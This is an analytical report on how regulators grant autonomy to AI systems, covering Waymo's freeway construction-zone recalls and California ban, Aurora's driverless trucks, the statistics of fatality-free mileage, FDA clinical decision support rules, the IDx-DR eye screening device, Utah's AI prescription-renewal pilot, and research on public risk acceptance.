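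Some of the trucks carried a person who was not driving, whom Land Line calls a "partner-requested observer". Aurora said an observer would ride along on the Phoenix route for the time being. On other routes that Aurora had not yet approved for driverless operation, the trucks carried a safety operator, whose job is to take control if necessary.

The limits on driving time apply to a safety driver, who may have to take over. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an organisation of truck inspectors, told Overdrive that they do not apply to an observer who has no interaction with the truck. Aurora's observers hold commercial driving licences and must still follow the rules on time spent on duty.

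By that account, an observer is neither in the loop nor on it. A passenger who isn't allowed to intervene adds no check on the software, even if having a person aboard is reassuring, so the miles still count as autonomous. If observers sometimes took the wheel, Aurora's mileage would overstate how far the software had driven alone.

Aurora planned to start carrying freight with nobody in the cab in the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. It launched its second generation of driverless trucks in July. The engineering company Roush aims to be building 1,000 of them a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

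### Why Waymo began on city streets

Waymo carried passengers in cities for years before it offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, though much of the industry had expected freeways to come first. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes Andrew Hawkins, who wrote in The Verge that companies had assumed freeways "would be the easy part" because they have no jaywalkers and no turns across oncoming traffic.

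Starting on city streets and adding freeways later makes more sense for a taxi with no driver. Many taxi trips stay within a city, so Waymo could run a business without freeways, although trips between distant districts took longer. If a robotaxi stops on a city street because it can't handle a situation, remote staff can help. Stopping is much riskier on a freeway, and the car has no driver to take over.

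Mistakes at high speed also do more damage, because a car at 65 miles an hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25. Waymo drove autonomously on freeways for years before offering freeway rides to the public, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

By May 2026, Waymo passengers could take freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, Roy and Gomes reported for Reuters. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all four cities.

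### The construction zone recall

Waymo told the US road safety regulator that its cars had entered closed construction zones 13 times, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The first six entries happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into zones that road crews had planned in advance. Because of the 13 entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected closures and responded to them.

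On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked the neighbouring lane as closed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police chased a Waymo that month as it sped through a construction zone with a couple inside. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.

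In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to correct it. This one covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Unlike the vehicles outside the recall, these could drive on freeways without a driver. Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that it was the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet. Earlier recalls dealt with problems including flooded roads and stopped school buses.

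Waymo gave two causes, which may have acted separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For example, if a truck ahead braked hard, the software might treat an empty lane as the safest place to go, even though the lane was empty because people were working in it.

The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, so that the car can stop in a shorter distance. Waymo also improved its identification of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a vehicle that had entered one.

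Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed some freeway operations on 25 June. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, first in Phoenix. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that passengers had to join a list and wait for approval, and that other cities would follow.

The entries show a weakness in defining an operational design domain by type of road. Road authorities keep freeways predictable, but a work crew can change one within an hour by setting out cones. The lanes then shift, the markings may conflict with the cones, and people are on foot where pedestrians are normally banned. The map may still show an ordinary freeway. A car that doesn't detect the change will continue at normal speed, as these did.

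A Level 3 car must prompt its driver to take over at roadworks, but it can do so only if it recognises them. Advance notice of closures is a stronger safeguard for planned work than for crashes or fallen loads, which nobody can map beforehand.

### California's freeway ban

Similar entries continued after the repairs. Wilkins reports at least eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026, by both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but Wilkins reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

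California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) recorded three Waymo cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These may be the same three cars, despite the different dates. If so, they entered before the update and are not evidence that it failed. On 6 November, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The patrol was running a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the vehicles behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that footage shows an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it.

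On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the entries posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in every city where it offered them, which by then included Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the company continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

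Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering more than 4,400 cars. A separate recall filed the same day dealt with intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The company must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards to regain access to California's freeways. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

Like the cones, the traffic break supports the conclusion that software needs some general ability to recognise when normal rules no longer apply. Otherwise, engineers will have to correct it one kind of exception at a time. No sign or map could have warned the car, because the police created the restriction as they drove. A human driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably still understand that two patrol cars weaving across the lanes meant "stay behind".

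### What miles without a death can prove

Aurora's trucks had no such public failure, but a clean record over a short distance is weak evidence of safety. If vehicles drive *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident only that their death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, which is why regulators accept safety cases.

In its 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*, the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a required distance of about 275 million miles. RAND concluded in the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

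The table applies the formula to Aurora's mileage, on the assumption that nobody died in any of those miles.

| Distance without a death | Highest compatible death rate, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 100,000 miles (Aurora, 2025) | 3,000 |
| 250,000 miles (Aurora, January 2026) | 1,200 |
| 440,000 miles (Aurora, June 2026) | 680 |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 |

Aurora's bound in June was more than 600 times RAND's benchmark because the trucks had driven too few miles for anyone to tell whether they are dangerous. An average human driver would have a 99.5% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a fatal crash, and a system 100 times as deadly would still have a 62% chance.

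Safe systems can also fail this test. A truck exactly as safe as the benchmark would average three fatal crashes in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. It would need to be about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Aurora expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If 200 trucks each drove 500 miles every day, they would need seven and a half years to cover 275 million miles. The company released four versions of its software in the first ten months of service, so few of the early miles would be evidence about the system in use at the end. A fair test for highway trucks would compare them with traffic on Interstates, which are safer than other roads, and would take about twice as many miles.

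The formula also treats each mile as an independent trial, which Waymo's experience calls into question. Five of its cars made the same kind of mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so near San Francisco on another. Cars with the same software share the same weaknesses, unlike human drivers, so one unusual situation can cause several failures at once. A fleet with a serious fault may still have a long clean record if it has not yet met the situation that triggers the fault.

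Collisions are more common than deaths, so they can provide useful evidence sooner. With no attributable collisions in 250,000 miles, Aurora could claim with the same confidence that such collisions happen less than once every 83,000 miles. That claim would still depend on how the company attributes blame.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo's vehicles have driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's rate with a human benchmark for each of 11 crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to the benchmark and that injuries in single-vehicle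 crashes were also significantly lower.

The miles in that comparison were driven before Waymo offered the public freeway rides, so the comparison covers city streets. Waymo's greatest advantage over human drivers is in intersection crashes, and limited-access highways have no intersections, so that advantage may not carry over.

Other comparisons also favour Waymo on the roads where it has mostly driven. An earlier one by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than for human drivers. They corrected for the type of vehicle and road, and for the many minor crashes that people never report, which would otherwise make human drivers look safer than they are.

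Insurance claims give a partly separate check, since insurers have their own reasons to record losses accurately. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with recent cars that had modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage does not come simply from comparing new cars with old ones.

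Waymo's own latest figures, which Sataua reports, cover 270 million miles to June 2026 and show 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury. The distance is close to RAND's 275 million, but Waymo had driven about 171 million of its miles by the end of 2025, when public freeway rides were weeks old. Too many of the miles were on city streets for the total to establish a death rate for freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the older miles may not describe the present system.

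The favourable crash figures are compatible with California's finding of an imminent hazard. Waymo said that its cars' entries into construction zones on Route 101 in November caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would not include them, even though they exposed workers to moving cars. To judge how well Waymo drives on freeways, a regulator would need to know its freeway mileage, its crashes there, and how many closures its cars handled correctly and how many they entered.

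## Medicine, where autonomy is granted task by task

Medical regulators usually permit software to do a stated task for a stated group of patients, so permission to diagnose one eye disease without a clinician does not extend to another. California, by contrast, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state at once. In the United States, even medical software that only gives advice may need permission, depending partly on whether a clinician can check what it recommends.

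### When advice counts as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. Many hospital programs do something of the kind, if only by warning a doctor that a patient is allergic to a drug. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of them through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, explains the four criteria a program must meet:

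1. The program does not take in or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, prints or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software when she decides about a patient.

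A program that fails any of these remains a device. Its maker can still sell it, but may first have to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective.

Under the first criterion, an AI tool that reads mammograms or chest X-rays is a device even if a radiologist makes the final decision. An exempt program may use the radiologist's written report, but not the image. Similarly, FDA treats a single laboratory blood sugar result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

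The fourth criterion is the most relevant to the choice between advice and autonomy. FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. In the earlier sepsis example, a warning that the program had no recent kidney test might have prompted the doctor to order one.

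This criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, so a program could meet it even if doctors seldom read the explanation and accepted nearly every recommendation. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test their design with users, but the exemption does not depend on evidence that doctors catch wrong advice.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced the revision on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but companies use it to predict which programs the FDA will regulate.

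The most practical change concerns programs that offer one recommendation instead of a list. In 2022 FDA said that a program giving a specific diagnosis or treatment failed the third criterion. FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that suggests a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. FDA could reverse this enforcement policy without any change in the law.

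This relief does not extend to urgent decisions. FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion and now considers it under the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may therefore be exempt from the device rules, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours is not. The sepsis program would probably be a device too, because sepsis is an emergency, and continuous monitoring of vital signs would also fail the first criterion.

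FDA's reasoning about urgency is based on the risk of automation bias. The agency recognises that this bias can cause errors of both omission and commission, and holds that it increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information. That is sensible, but having time to check advice does not ensure that people check it well, since the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions in experiments were not treating emergencies.

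Aviation regulators responded to a similar shortage of time by ordering pilots to obey collision advisories. That is compatible with FDA's rule, which gives urgent advice more scrutiny. If the person receiving the advice cannot check it, somebody has to test the machine thoroughly beforehand.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, may cause no symptoms at first, but doctors can often prevent blindness if they find it early. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye examinations, which many miss.

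In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff photograph both eyes with a specified camera. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, she should be tested again in 12 months. The software makes the diagnosis autonomously, but it does not treat anyone.

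Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after brief training. Specialists at a separate reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed photographs and scans. The analysis covered 819 people.

| | Software detected disease | Software did not | Total |
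|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity, the share of affected people whom the software detected, was therefore 87.4%. Specificity, the share of unaffected people whom it correctly cleared, was 89.5%. The published figures, corrected for the way the researchers had recruited patients, were 87.2% and 90.7%. By either calculation, the software exceeded the thresholds set before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

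A patient who receives a result needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Of the 581 people whom the software cleared, 25 (about 4%) had the disease. Of the 238 whom it referred, 65 (27%) did not need the referral. An unnecessary referral means an extra appointment. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly enough for the next test, due in a year, to help. For many patients, the relevant comparison is with having no eye examination at all.

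The authorisation excludes people for whom those assumptions fail. The device is for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics should not use it for anyone who has persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. They also should not use it during pregnancy, when the disease can progress very quickly. These conditions serve as an operational design domain, and clinic staff can check most of them by asking the patient.

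The software also checks the quality of the photographs before it looks for disease. If they are inadequate, staff can retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If the software still cannot use them, it gives no diagnosis and the patient should see an eye specialist. In the trial it gave a result for about 96% of people. This handover is much easier than the one in a Level 3 car, because the patient can safely wait for an appointment and nobody has to take over within seconds.

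### Prescription renewals in Utah

The eye test can refer a patient but cannot prescribe for her, whereas a pilot scheme in Utah is meant to let software authorise the supply of a drug. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules for a company testing an AI product. It signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, and the pilot opened in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI participate legally in renewal decisions.

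The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, describes the process:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system matches the names and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
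3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent tests.
4. The AI either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor.

The AI must also hand off cases that fall outside clinical guidelines or involve conflicting information. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. When the service opened, patients the AI turned down could get a free video consultation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

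The agreement listed 192 drugs, though later accounts give 191 or about 190. The drugs include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

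The last exclusion is looser than it sounds. The signed list includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that both need blood tests for safe use. It also cites Jaiswal and colleagues, who wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. A rule for passing difficult cases to a doctor cannot work if the software lacks the information that makes a case difficult.

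### Three stages of review

Under the agreement, Doctronic's system was to gain independence in stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals by itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Only the first stage has a human in the loop. In the second stage, a doctor may discover a mistake after the patient has started taking the pills, so the review protects later patients better than the current one.

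There are conflicting accounts of the thresholds. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 reviewed requests in each group of medicines, not 250 patients in all. The drug list has nine classes, so if those are the groups, doctors would have to review up to 2,250 requests in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires all of them to be reviewed. The office may have changed the terms, since it can amend Doctronic's plan in writing.

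The evidence does not show the pilot moving past its first stage. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, when Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare also placed the pilot in its first stage seven months after it began, and quoted Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle as saying that doctors were still in the loop. Nonalgorithmic's account from November describes the later stages as part of the design but does not report a move to them. By the definitions used for other systems, Utah's "autonomous" prescriber was advisory for at least most of its first year.

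### The medical board's demand for suspension

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service had opened. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The board also objected that nobody had consulted it.

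The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot if it failed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to help review the data, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the two sides have since formed a joint working group.

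The reply was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it did little to address the board's main objection, which applies to the stages in which no doctor looks at a renewal before the patient receives the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to that objection in its May memorandum. It accepted that missing medical records matter most in long-term illness, and that the pilot serves patients with such illnesses. But it pointed out that ordinary renewals also rest on limited information. Covering doctors often work through queues of requests without much individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. The office also cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and argued that a strict requirement for medical records would exclude many of them.

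It therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage each patient to share her medical record or accept a free video appointment, and would note her reason if she declined both. This would produce useful data on why records are hard to obtain, but it would not protect a patient who declines both and whose kidneys have worsened without her knowledge.

The office was stricter about particular drugs and proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding before each renewal, and patients would need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor. The office thereby conceded part of the board's case, because its proposals restore a doctor's assessment for the drugs most likely to do serious harm. State of Utah's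 *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the board, lists the removal of one drug and better requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

### What the agreement figures measure

The company and the state have published several figures for how often doctors agree with the AI, from 91% to more than 99%. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things.

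At the launch, a state spokesperson gave the highest figure, telling Axios that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Doctronic's data. The figure probably comes from a company study, cited in the agreement, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Those consultations were for new complaints, not renewals, and the AI and the doctor gave the same main diagnosis in only 81% of them. The study is therefore poor evidence of whether the AI can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsuitable.

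The state's data for the first five months do concern renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious. For every 1,000 cases, those percentages would give:

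| The AI's choice | Cases | First doctor agreed | First doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |

The company's figure of 97% comes from the same renewals. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the renewals. In the table, the second doctor would have approved about 43 of the 65 questioned renewals, and neither doctor accepted the other 22.

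Both figures are correct, but 91% better reflects how an individual doctor responds to the AI. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the rate of agreement. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor. If referrals count too, the first doctor agreed with the AI's choice in about 85% of all cases.

According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another. This shows that some disagreement is normal, but it doesn't show that the AI is right, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered and could make the same mistake if it was incomplete. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new illness, the reviewer might not have known about it either.

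Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many of its referrals doctors thought were too cautious. That could have spared up to 87 patients in the table an unnecessary delay, but the AI might also have approved some of the 193 cases that doctors thought it was right to refer. The state welcomed the caution and wrote in its data sheet that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, TechTarget reports.

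### The figures to September

In October 2026 the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

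The AI thus completed at most about a quarter of requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the five-month data. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages are calculated from different totals. Requests may include people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list, while the state's percentages may cover only cases that the AI assessed. Until the state publishes how it counts requests and cases, readers cannot tell from either percentage how often a typical patient gets a renewal.

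The 13 cases fit the earlier data better. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, 13 would be about 2% of them, close to the 3% that neither doctor accepted in the first five months. The cases are also consistent with Doctronic's public statement that it knows of no adverse events, because a doctor could stop an unsuitable renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

For the same reason, the record so far is weak evidence for removing the doctor. Even if no one had reviewed the renewals, 600 without an adverse event would show with 95% confidence only that such events happen less than once in 200 renewals, and here doctors had filtered the renewals first. If the third stage had applied from the start, a review of 5% to 10% of renewals would probably have included only one of the 13 questioned cases, and only after the patient had received the drug.

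The state has begun its own review of the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. It also has not yet shown that the pilot helps patients. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it lacked robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages. The benefit could be large, because people who run out of medicine can be seriously harmed, but the pilot would have to show that its users would otherwise have gone without.

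### Malpractice cover and the named prescriber

Ordinarily the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Under the Utah agreement, a renewal authorised by the AI can still carry a doctor's name, but the state's licensing division will not discipline the doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it leaves the patient with a named doctor who did not make the decision.

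Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The agreement leaves patients free to sue the company. But insurance helps a patient only if she can establish a claim. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not yet settled whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor.

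The company's terms of service made it harder for patients to bring a claim. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the terms denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides mention updated terms that clarify liability. But according to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues reported in an article published at the end of August that the terms deny a doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration.

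### First prescriptions for acne

Utah has since allowed an AI system to start a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health, another company, launched a pilot in September that offers adults creams and other topical treatments for acne. The system analyses photographs of the face and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne.

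A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. This pilot may be safer than the one for renewals, even though it covers first prescriptions, because the choice of drugs is narrow. An unsuitable acne cream will usually do less damage than an unsuitable blood thinner.

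Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises questions about whether the software is a medical device and whether it needed FDA's permission. FDA's guidance suggests that it is a device, since it analyses images for a medical purpose and deals directly with patients. Dealing directly with patients also suggests that Doctronic is a device, because the exemption covers only software that advises health care professionals. FDA has nevertheless signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

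### Conditions for acting alone

The eye test and the Utah pilots all limit the software to a specific task, but some limits are easier to check than others. A clinic can ask whether a patient is pregnant or has had eye surgery. The renewal system has to exclude patients whose condition has changed, and some of them will not know that it has. Waymo's cars had a similar problem with construction zones. Recent test results would help the renewal system much as notice of road closures helps a car.

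Each system also has a defined way to pass a case to a person. Most patients can wait for a doctor, but someone who has run out of blood pressure pills may go without them while the request is in a queue. The free video consultation is therefore a safety measure as well as a convenience.

The FDA required trial evidence before clinics could use the eye test, while Utah is collecting much of its evidence from patients already using the service. Utah's method is reasonable while doctors approve every renewal, but it will become much weaker if the pilot reaches the third stage. With 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 50. If 2% of renewals were unsuitable, reviewers would expect to find one a month and could take many months to notice that the rate had doubled.

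TechTarget reports that Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company wins permission for a system and then changes it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, including some that patients inject, but results for the current drugs would provide little evidence about the added ones.

Utah can withdraw its permission at any time and for any reason, which gives it more freedom to act than most regulators have, but it has not stated when it would do so. The eye test had to exceed minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity fixed before the trial began. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates the company must report, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum the system must reach before doctors stop approving its renewals.

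## Which AI risks the public accepts

Officials can permit an AI system without the public accepting its risks. Utah's officials kept their prescription pilot running over the medical licensing board's objections, and neither group had measured what patients thought. People tolerate driving, which kills many thousands a year, but resist some activities that have killed few. Research since the 1960s suggests that they also care who chose the risk, who controls it and who benefits from it.

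### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) tried to infer acceptable risk from what people do. He argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show which balances people have accepted. Starr compared the death rates and benefits of various activities and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

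The famous figure of 1,000 is unreliable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that risk rose with about the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves differ so much in steepness that they cross, so no single ratio separates them. The involuntary curve also rested on only four points, and Starr had no measured benefit for one of them, natural hazards. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, whereas another reasonable method gave about $100.

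Otway and Cohen still thought that control and the chance to avoid a risk were important to whether people accept it. Their more fundamental criticism was that people respond to risks as they perceive them, which accident records don't measure. In medical AI, for example, a patient who doesn't know that software analyzed her scan has not accepted the software's risks by having the scan.

### Dread, familiarity and control

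In a study published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether the risk was voluntary, familiar and controllable. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst extreme on all nine. Slovic later showed that most such characteristics fall into two groups. The first, dread, covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second, unfamiliarity, covers risks that are new, hard to observe or slow to do harm. The more people dreaded a technology, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

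An automated car looks different by these standards to the person inside it and to someone on the pavement.

| Factor | Passenger in the car | Pedestrian beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Chose the ride and could have travelled another way | Did not choose the car and can avoid it only by staying off the street |
| Control | Cannot steer, but can usually ask the car to stop | Cannot influence the car or catch a driver's eye |
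| Benefit | Gets the journey | Gets nothing directly, but gains if the cars make streets safer |
| Familiarity | Learns with each ride how the car behaves | Sees the car pass but may not know how it will react |
| Dread | May fear being trapped in a car that makes a mistake | May fear that the car will not recognise her |

The pedestrian therefore has more reason to object, even if her chance of dying is smaller. Ordinary cars impose a risk on her too, but she has lived with them all her life and can usually see who is driving. Limited-access highways have few pedestrians, but the other drivers and road crews there did not choose to share the road with automated cars either.

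### Machines that make moral decisions

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) tested whether people care if a person or a machine makes a decision when the outcome is the same. They ran online experiments in the United States and Canada. In most of them, one group read about a person making a life-and-death decision and another read about a computer making it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide.

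The table shows three of the experiments, each with about 240 recruits. Cohen's *d* measures the size of an effect much as Hedges' *g* does, and researchers usually count values of at least 0.8 as large.

| Decision | Rating if a machine decides | Rating if a person decides | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| A missile strike that killed four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
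| Risky surgery on a child, which succeeded | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

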